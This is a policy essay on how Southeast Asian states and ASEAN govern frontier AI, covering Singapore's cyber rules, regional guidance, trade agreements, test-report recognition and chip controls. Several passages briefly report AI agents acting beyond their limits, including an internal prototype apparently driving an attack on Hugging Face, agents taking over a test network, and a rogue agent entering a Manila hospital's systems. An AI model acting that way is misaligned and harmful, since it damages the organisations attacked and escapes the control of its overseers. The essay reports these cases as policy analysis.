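Singapore acted earlier, with its Cyber Security Agency warning on 15 April that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw from months to hours. The agency had seen no signs of such misuse at the time, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026). *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats* (Galvez, 2026) reported that by 11 May the government had directed operators of critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks to strengthen their security.

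The same month, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told Parliament that it had not yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from beginning to end, but called this "a matter of time". The attack on Hugging Face happened about two months later.

Singapore then tightened its binding rules. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) describes a new version of the Cybersecurity Code of Practice, which covers 11 sectors, including healthcare, and is due to take effect by the end of July. Operators must use a government-developed tool to detect intruders, and every board member, rather than one knowledgeable director, must help oversee cybersecurity. Boards must also keep a written plan for reducing risks and recovering from attacks, and review it at least once a year. A separate code will require operators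 that use cloud services to make sure their providers have adequate safeguards.

These serious duties fall on the organisations that an agent might attack, whereas Singapore has approached developers with requests. In October K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others. He mainly asked for transparency, so that governments know exactly what has happened in real time, and for early warning of incidents (AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026)). He said the companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026)).

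Shanmugam said he was asking because countries depend on these companies, which have the technology and the resources. He also compared the most advanced AI cybersecurity tools with powerful weapons and favoured care over who gets them. Few governments let weapons manufacturers decide who gets their products, so his comparison supports a stronger rule than the voluntary arrangement he described.

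MDDI (2025) told Singapore's Parliament that broad legislation, such as the data-protection, workplace-fairness and broadcasting acts, covered many AI risks. None of these acts was written to stop a dangerous model. By October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The government had received no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking its agencies, so it has some time to design the rules before a crisis.

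### Should these states regulate frontier developers at all?

Officials in Jakarta or Manila could reasonably argue that, because their countries host few, if any, frontier developers, Southeast Asian states should protect systems at home and leave the developers to the countries where they build their models. Officials cannot easily inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and a small team of regulators might achieve more by helping hospitals install security updates.

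Domestic protection has a large advantage because it works regardless of who is attacking. A hospital with tested backups can recover whether the intruder was a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a teenager with a downloaded model. AISI recommends ordinary cybersecurity as the most effective response to what its agents did, and a cautious human reviewer stopped the worst attempt.

Downloadable models strengthen this argument, since no regulator can recall them once they are released. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the pattern held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. It may take longer, since AISI warns that its results cannot be used to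 predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

Either way, preparation is slow by comparison. Singapore's critical-infrastructure operators have until the end of 2027 to obtain its highest cybersecurity certificate for their supporting systems. A provincial hospital in the Philippines, with fewer staff and older computers, would probably need longer. The December test also suggests that defence alone may not be enough, because the models took over a network that already had strong controls. It is less clear how the models would perform against people actively trying to keep them out.

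The argument also depends on what the rules abroad require. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it exempts models used only for research before they reach the market. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Its rule on loss of control covers cases that cause death or bodily injury.

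These laws might not cover the Manila case. The agent was an unreleased prototype, so the European exemption might apply. Such a case is realistic, because the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. California's rule on loss of control would probably not apply if no patient was hurt during the nine-hour failure. Even when a developer has to report an incident, the report goes to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, who may have no duty to notify a hospital in Manila.

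Foreign rules can do more about biological weapons, a risk that securing domestic computers doesn't reduce. If California or China required developers to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, people in Thailand would be safer even without Thai inspections of laboratories. Thailand could add its own controls on pathogens and prepare its hospitals for outbreaks, but it would still have little say over how much risk the foreign regulator accepted, even though a disease released in another country could reach Thailand within days.

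The argument is persuasive on inspecting laboratories and testing models before release, where a Southeast Asian regulator would mostly repeat work that others can do better. It is much weaker on warning and compensation, because a foreign regulator has little reason to make sure a Philippine hospital learns of an attack or recovers its costs.

The Philippines could fill the gap in warnings with a short act. Any AI company with customers in the country would have to tell a local organisation within 72 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered that organisation's systems. A developer that wanted to keep its Philippine customers would have a reason to comply, as xAI had a reason to negotiate over Grok. The act would not stop a stranger running a downloaded model, and a developer with no business in the country could ignore it. But it could have let the hospital in Manila start checking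 its patients' files up to 18 days sooner than a voluntary arrangement that might have taken three weeks to warn it.

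## How national rules connect with ASEAN and global governance

If an AI agent entered the systems of a hospital in Manila and another in Bangkok, a Philippine act that made AI companies warn local organisations would help only the Manila hospital. An ASEAN-wide rule would help both, but ASEAN cannot impose one. Its eleven members would have to agree on it in a treaty or each pass their own law.

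### Why ASEAN issues guidance

The European Union can bind companies in all its member states with a single regulation, as it did with the AI Act. ASEAN has no parliament with legislative authority, and its members keep full sovereignty, as *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) explains. The ASEAN charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so one reluctant government can hold up a text. The secretariat in Jakarta cannot fine a company or order a member to amend a law.

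ASEAN's members also differ greatly in what they could enforce. In September 2025 Trajano found that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no national AI strategy or agency. Laos might have nobody to enforce a rule strict enough to improve on Singapore's practice. Voluntary guidance avoids this problem by letting each government do as much as it can, but it also lets a capable government do nothing.

Trajano thinks the risks now call for more binding rules, with Singapore as a possible benchmark. ASEAN members can make binding rules by treaty, but each country must first approve the treaty under its own constitution. Approval can take a long time when the country causing a problem is not the one suffering most from it. For example, Indonesia took twelve years to ratify the agreement ASEAN members signed in 2002 on smoke from forest fires, which often drifts from Indonesia to Singapore and Malaysia.

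### The AI guide and its supplement

ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, released in February 2024, sets out seven principles: transparency, fairness, security, reliability, privacy, accountability and human-centricity. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, calls it a baseline standard for the region (Kao, 2026). The guide is addressed mainly to companies and has no legal force, so governments are not required to follow it.

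A supplement on generative AI followed in 2025. It is also voluntary and covers risks such as deepfakes, false answers, copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information. The same year, ASEAN approved a roadmap meant to give members practical tools for applying the principles.

Much of this guidance began in Singapore. Before chairing the 2024 meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers, Singapore's government told Parliament it hoped to work with other members on AI governance, according to MCI's *Feasibility of Establishing Body to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. The guide published that year closely follows Singapore's 2020 framework, including the advice to match human involvement to the risk. The supplement's recommendations cover the same nine subjects as Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI.

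It is much harder to find a provision in a member's law that came from the guide. Brunei published a national guide with a similar approach, but that is also soft law. Vietnam's AI Law shares several of the principles, but the ASEAN guides largely agree with texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, according to Liu's abstract on Solum's blog. Vietnam could have taken fairness or transparency from any of them.

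Vietnam's law puts its heaviest duties on the provider, a role that appears in the European Union's AI Act but not in the ASEAN guide. This choice of terms suggests that the drafters didn't work mainly from the guide, which would more likely have led them to divide the duties between developers and deployers.

### The AI safety network

In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an AI safety network called ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN (2025)). Members take part voluntarily. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions, which include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards.

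Under the declaration, ministers have to decide how the network will operate and who will pay for it, and Malaysia coordinates the work. These tasks concern setting up the network, and the declaration does not require any member to test a model or report an incident. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia*, and Kao said in July 2026 that the network would be formally established before the end of the year.

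Even a voluntary network could help a hospital in Bangkok. If Philippine officials learned that an AI agent had broken into a hospital in Manila, they could send the details to a known contact in every other ASEAN capital, who could check for the same intruder. But the officials would have to learn of the attack first, and the network gives them no power to make a developer in California report it.

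The network could also fund tests that no member would fund alone. Few developers have a strong commercial reason to check whether their chatbots give instructions for self-harm in Khmer, Lao or Burmese. One shared set of tests would cost far less than several national ones, and the governments with the smallest budgets would gain the most.

### The digital economy agreement

On 14 November 2026, ASEAN's eleven members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on subjects including data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It will take effect 180 days after the signing, around 13 May 2027, and replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement.

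Some members may join the agreement late. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld before the signing that the country would have to ratify it. The Philippines joined another large trade pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), 17 months after it took effect for the first members.

DEFA's text was still not public the day after the ministers signed it, according to yam News' *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026). The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, had tried to influence the wording 20 months before the signing by drawing up recommendations for the draft.

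A legally binding treaty can still require very little on a particular subject. A clause saying that members "shall cooperate" on AI binds them, but almost any meeting would satisfy it. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written a year before the signing, Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO expected DEFA's AI provisions to cover cooperation and shared good practice but impose no binding obligations. ASEAN's statement on the end of the negotiations (2026) mentions AI only as an example of an emerging technology. On this evidence, DEFA is unlikely to make any member test models or report incidents.

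DEFA may affect AI more through its rules on other subjects than through any on AI itself. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that the agreement covers source-code protection. Such clauses usually stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. They protect trade secrets, but a badly drafted clause could prevent a safety inspector from examining a program that had injured someone. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada avoids this problem by letting regulators demand code for a specific investigation.

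Vietnam could probably accept such a clause easily, because the accountability duties in its AI Law already exclude source code and model parameters. Thailand and the Philippines have not yet passed their AI laws, so they could still give inspectors more access. They would benefit from checking DEFA's exceptions before drafting that power, since amending a treaty requires every party's consent.

JETRO also expected broad exceptions. It predicted that DEFA's rules on data flows would resemble RCEP's, which let each state decide what its public policy requires. It expected Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand to keep their rules on storing data domestically. Wired-Gov reported in June that the agreement leaves members considerable "policy space".

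Because DEFA is not yet in force, no government has had to change an AI rule to comply with it. Its most useful feature may be that members need not all act at the same time. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that countries ready for a project can start it and let others join later. Two governments could therefore try sharing AI test results without waiting for the other nine.

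### A Singapore test report in Hanoi

Two countries share a principle if both say, for example, that AI should be fair. Their rules are *interoperable* if complying with one country's rules, or the evidence of doing so, counts in the other. Shared principles make this easier but don't guarantee it. A vendor may satisfy regulators in Singapore that its program is fair and still have to repeat every test in Vietnam.

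Suppose a vendor has developed a lending program and tested it for a bank in Singapore with the government's AI Verify software. The vendor now wants to sell the program to a bank in Hanoi, which would use it to decide large loans without a credit officer. That use is on Vietnam's high-risk list, so the program needs a conformity assessment but not an outside certificate. The vendor can therefore put the Singapore test report in its technical file and show it to an inspector from Vietnam's science ministry.

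The inspector may read the report, but nothing obliges him to accept its conclusions. How useful it is depends on the part.

| Part of the report | Useful in Vietnam? | What the inspector would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when data is damaged or missing | Mostly | Proof that the Hanoi bank runs the same version |
| Logs and controls for human intervention | Partly | Evidence that the bank's own staff use them |
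| Accuracy of loan decisions | Hardly | A test on Vietnamese borrowers |
| Comparison between groups of borrowers | Hardly | Results for groups that matter in Vietnam, such as ethnic minorities |
| Overall verdict | No, because AI Verify sets no ethical pass marks | A judgment against Vietnam's requirements |

In a hypothetical case, the program refused 6 percent of the borrowers in Singapore who would have repaid. The Hanoi bank then tested it on 2,000 old loans that customers had repaid, and it refused 420 of them, or 21 percent. Many of the refused customers were market traders who dealt in cash and had little credit history. The Singapore figure was correct and the vendor hid nothing, but an inspector who relied on that figure would have approved a program that refused a fifth of the bank's good customers.

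The vendor can strengthen the report by naming the exact version it tested, publishing its method and having an independent laboratory repeat the main results. It can also supply a table matching each test to the Vietnamese requirement it addresses. Singapore and the United States published such a table, known as a crosswalk, for AI Verify and the American risk-management framework in 2023. With a crosswalk, an inspector doesn't have to learn a foreign framework, though the table can't make two different tests equivalent.

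Vietnam would have to give the report legal weight itself. Its science ministry could tell inspectors to accept named foreign tests for particular requirements, or the two governments could sign a *mutual recognition arrangement*, in which each accepts reports from laboratories that the other has approved. ASEAN has had one for electrical equipment since 2002, which works because an electric kettle that is safe in Singapore will normally be safe in Hanoi. A lending program's accuracy, however, depends on the people it assesses, so an arrangement for AI should probably cover security tests and record-keeping but leave accuracy to local testing.

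Recognition could still save vendors a substantial amount. If testing the program in full costs US$100,000 and 60 percent of the work does not depend on local borrowers, recognition would cut the cost in each additional country to US$40,000. A small company selling in five countries would then pay US$260,000 for testing instead of US$500,000. Inspectors would also have more time for the tests where national differences matter.

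Liu considers interoperability, rather than identical legislation, the region's next challenge. Singapore could work on this when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to align the region's approaches to AI governance and will invest in shared governance toolkits. A common format for test reports would be a modest start and would need no new law.

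### What global bodies offer a state without frontier developers

A government with no frontier AI laboratory in its country needs to know what foreign models can do and what has gone wrong with them. Global bodies provide some of this information, but usually only after a developer or another government has decided to release it. The government may also want some influence over how foreign governments regulate these models.

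Singapore has the best technical access of the five. It was the only Southeast Asian founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024. According to IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the country announced a joint report with Japan in February 2025 on testing the safety of language models in ten languages (US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025)).

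Tests like these can reveal that a safeguard works in English but fails in another language, which matters more in Indonesia than in the United States. They also give Singapore's engineers practice that reading a foreign report would not. But membership of the network doesn't entitle Singapore to examine unreleased models. The British institute gets early access through arrangements with the developers, and it doesn't have to share everything it finds. Officials in the Philippines can read the published results for free, but they have no say in which languages or dangers the institutes test.

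Every government can take part in discussions of AI governance at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual dialogue among governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI. The Philippine journalist Maria Ressa is a member of the panel. The panel cannot make companies hand over test results, so its reports will depend on what developers and researchers disclose. The reports could still help a small health ministry understand the risks without relying on a vendor.

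Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Teo used it to present AI as a potential force for good and to describe Singapore's governance work (GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*). Kao concluded from the meeting that governments would have to show concrete actions before they met again in 2027. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further in New York, calling for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). A small state can put such an idea on the agenda, but an institution that inspected frontier laboratories would need the consent of the United States and China, where most of those laboratories are.

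The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has had AI principles since 2019. Singapore adheres to them without being a member. They may have more effect on Indonesia and Thailand, because both are applying to join the OECD, which reviews applicants' laws and policies against its standards. The principles are too general to determine, for instance, who should compensate an injured patient under an Indonesian AI act.

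The G7's Hiroshima process, begun in 2023, is aimed more directly at developers. Under its voluntary code of conduct, developers should test advanced models, reduce the risks and report publicly on the models' capabilities. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, so an official in Hanoi can compare what several developers say about their security. However, companies write their own answers and can choose not to take part.

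Japan has also taken this approach to ASEAN directly. In January 2026 its communications minister and ASEAN's digital ministers adopted a statement on promoting "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, according to *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bernama's *Japan, ASEAN Agree To Cooperate On AI Development* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to work together on new AI models and related laws. Help with drafting could be valuable to a ministry with few AI specialists, and it would give Japan some influence over the drafts.

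### Indonesia in a Chinese-led organisation

In July 2026 Indonesia became a founding member of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports that 29 countries took part in the signing, including Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. As a founder, Indonesia can help shape WAICO's working rules and early projects. It also gains regular contact with officials from China, whose companies make the strongest downloadable models.

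That contact could help in an emergency. If someone used a Chinese model to help attack Indonesian hospitals, the communications ministry would know whom to call in Beijing. But an organisation of governments does not by itself bind companies. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to give Indonesia test results only if they had promised to or Chinese law required it.

Singapore has engaged with a US-led AI initiative without ruling out WAICO. MDDI's *Singapore's Position on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Association*, an answer to questions in Parliament, says that Singapore was considering an invitation to WAICO alongside its other engagements. The answer also says that ASEAN has no position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on semiconductors and AI supply chains. Singapore took part in the Pax Silica summit in December 2025, which agreed a non-binding declaration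 on technology and economic security (MDDI (2025)). It described its participation as cooperation "on the basis of mutual benefit" (MDDI (2026)).

None of this forces a country to choose a side yet. Malaysia can belong to WAICO and still host American data centres. Liu sees a problem developing over the word "trustworthy", which every framework uses. ASEAN's guidance bases trust on transparency and oversight, whatever country a system comes from, while members of a supply-chain alliance may trust a system because of where its maker is based.

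Suppose a Jakarta hospital tests two models on Indonesian medical notes, and the Chinese one makes half as many mistakes as the American one. A rule based on test results would favour the Chinese model, but a supplier that had promised to use only American-aligned technology could not offer it. Mutual recognition of test reports would then lose much of its value, because a good report would no longer be enough to sell the system.

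### Lobbying and trade agreements

Foreign companies have both formal and informal ways to be heard in the region. The US-ASEAN Business Council (2026) describes itself as the only US-based group that ASEAN's charter recognises as a supporting organisation, a status that gives it standing but no vote.

In Indonesia, the lobbying concerns two draft presidential regulations. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported in June that the communications ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat. The drafts set broad principles for AI and aim to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. The ministry is therefore seeking investment from an industry it plans to regulate, which gives the richest companies more influence than their arguments alone would.

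The regulations were still unsigned in the autumn. This is weak evidence that lobbying delayed them, because officials had already described the ethics text as nearly finished in February. The evidence is slightly clearer in Vietnam, where the final list of high-risk systems came close to the American business groups' request to leave out AI that only supports human decisions. The drafters may have agreed with the groups or reached the same view separately. A company's request is also not necessarily bad for the public, since the engineers who build a system may be the first to notice that a reporting deadline is impractical.

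Trade agreements are a stronger form of pressure because a government that signs one accepts legal limits on its later choices. In July 2025 the White House announced the framework of a deal under which Indonesia would recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, making it easier for companies to send Indonesians' data there. Indonesia's data-protection law gives the job of overseeing transfers abroad to an agency that the government has not yet clearly opened, so trade negotiators in effect dealt with one of the agency's hardest questions before it had any staff.

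Indonesia also offered to suspend import declarations for intangible products, such as downloaded software, in talks with the United States. Wired-Gov reports that in DEFA it kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports. A government can thus keep a power in a regional agreement but bargain it away in talks with Washington, where refusing may lead to a higher tariff on its shoes and furniture.

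Singapore and Vietnam accepted a firmer rule on source code years ago, when they joined the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement. Members cannot require foreign companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it, except for software used in critical infrastructure. A popular chatbot might count as mass-market software, but programmers don't write a model's parameters, so lawyers could argue over whether the rule protects those parameters.

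These agreements leave more room for safety rules than companies sometimes imply. They mostly restrict discrimination against foreigners, customs duties on digital products, limits on data transfers and forced disclosure of code. A Philippine law requiring every AI company to warn organisations whose systems its agents had entered would do none of these. A law requiring foreign developers to hand over their training code before selling a chatbot would be much easier to challenge.

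### Chips and data centres

The United States can also influence AI in Southeast Asia without a signed agreement with governments there. It claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology, even after they have left the country, and can require a licence to sell or move them. A data-centre company in Thailand that breaks these rules may lose access to the chips altogether. This is *extraterritorial reach*, the application of a law to conduct outside the state that made it. Indonesia's data-protection law also has extraterritorial reach, but Indonesia controls nothing that foreign AI companies need as much as chips.

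The United States tightened its chip export controls in November 2026. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), experts thought the restrictions could bring reputational risks and dampen the region's AI plans, but also saw a chance to toughen oversight.

Existing law has helped enforce American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about the destination of servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Deceiving a supplier was already a crime in Singapore, so prosecutors did not need an AI statute or a local copy of the American rules. That July, Malaysia instead introduced a permit requirement for exporting or transshipping American AI chips.

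The records that data centres need to comply with American chip export controls could also serve AI safety. A data centre has to know who uses its computers, and how much, to show that restricted chips have not reached a prohibited buyer. A regulator could use the same records to find out who was running an AI agent that had attacked a hospital. At present, the American government has a stronger reason to request these records than Indonesian or Thai officials do, because no local AI rule depends on them.

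Teo expects the region's data centre capacity to triple between 2025 and 2030, according to Baharudin. In *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Pitlo (2026) writes that China's Alibaba Cloud opened two data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor in June. Pitlo adds that an upgraded trade agreement between China and ASEAN, which also covers the digital economy, was due to take effect on 1 December.

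Hosting these computers gives a government some power. If a rogue agent launched an attack from a server near Bangkok, Thai officials could use their emergency cybersecurity powers against the company that owned the server. The developer might be able to restart the agent elsewhere within minutes, so these powers would be more useful for preserving evidence than for ending the attack.

Governments could also attach conditions to the land, electricity and permits that a data centre needs. They might require operators to identify their largest customers, keep logs for a year and name an engineer whom officials can reach at night. Companies would probably accept these terms more readily than inspections of their models, because complying would cost little compared with a data centre full of chips.

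The region's governments compete for the same investment. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, mainly over electricity and land, and much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. When Singapore resumed approvals, it could be selective because many companies still wanted to be there. A Thai province that imposed costly AI conditions on its own could lose a project to Malaysia. If the main host countries adopted the same few conditions, a company could no longer avoid them by moving from one of those countries to another.

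A government gains bargaining power over a company once the company's data centre is running. A company that has spent US$2 billion on buildings and power lines cannot move them to another country, so it may accept a new reporting duty that it would have resisted before building. Investors know this and often demand long-term guarantees before they build, so a government that wants safety conditions should put them in the first permit.

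Hosting data centres also gives a country limited leverage over AI developers. OpenAI can change how it trains a model without asking the owner of a server farm in Johor. The host country can learn more about how companies use AI on its territory, but threatening to withhold computing power would change a developer's safety tests only if the country had an unusually large share of the world's supply.

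### Are these states rule-takers?

Many scholars see the world's digital rules as coming from the European Union, the United States and China, with smaller states adopting them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version of this the Brussels Effect. Companies may follow European rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, or other governments may copy European laws into their own. Liu tests for the second form, called the *de jure* effect, by comparing the approaches of the four countries he studies with the EU's AI Act.

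Liu finds that none of the four states reproduces the European framework. They agree on principles but differ sharply on what their rules cover, how they classify risk, which authorities are responsible and who is liable for harm. He calls this selective adaptation. He sees the states as active participants and thinks ASEAN's voluntary guidance works largely as intended, by providing a common minimum on which members build different systems.

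Vietnam's law supports Liu's argument. It uses the European concepts of providers, high-risk systems and conformity assessments, but defines medium risk in terms of deception and requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims even if everyone followed the rules. The European AI Act has no such compensation rule. Thailand's agency also reworked its European-style draft. Indonesia is outside Liu's comparison, but its plan to make platforms pay for training on news goes further than American or European copyright law.

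A law that differs from the European one is not necessarily home-grown. If American companies persuaded Hanoi to narrow its high-risk list, the law would look less European because of American pressure. To distinguish local adaptation from outside pressure, a researcher would need the successive drafts and the comments on them, as well as the final laws that Liu compares. The rejected requests would be especially informative. For example, Vietnam kept numerical thresholds that the business groups opposed, so it did not accept everything they asked for.

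The view that Southeast Asian states are rule-takers is better supported for technology than for legislation. Teo argues that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and should concentrate on governing it well and choosing their own partners. Singapore has developed SEA-LION, an open model for Southeast Asian languages, and recent versions adapt foreign models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can decide how to train these versions on Malay or Thai, but the developer of the underlying model chose most of the original data and safeguards.

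Southeast Asian states can write their own rules for a bank's lending program or a deepfake, and can often enforce them. They can also decide what a local hospital may do with a frontier model, but the foreign company that develops the model and that company's government decide what tests it must pass before release.
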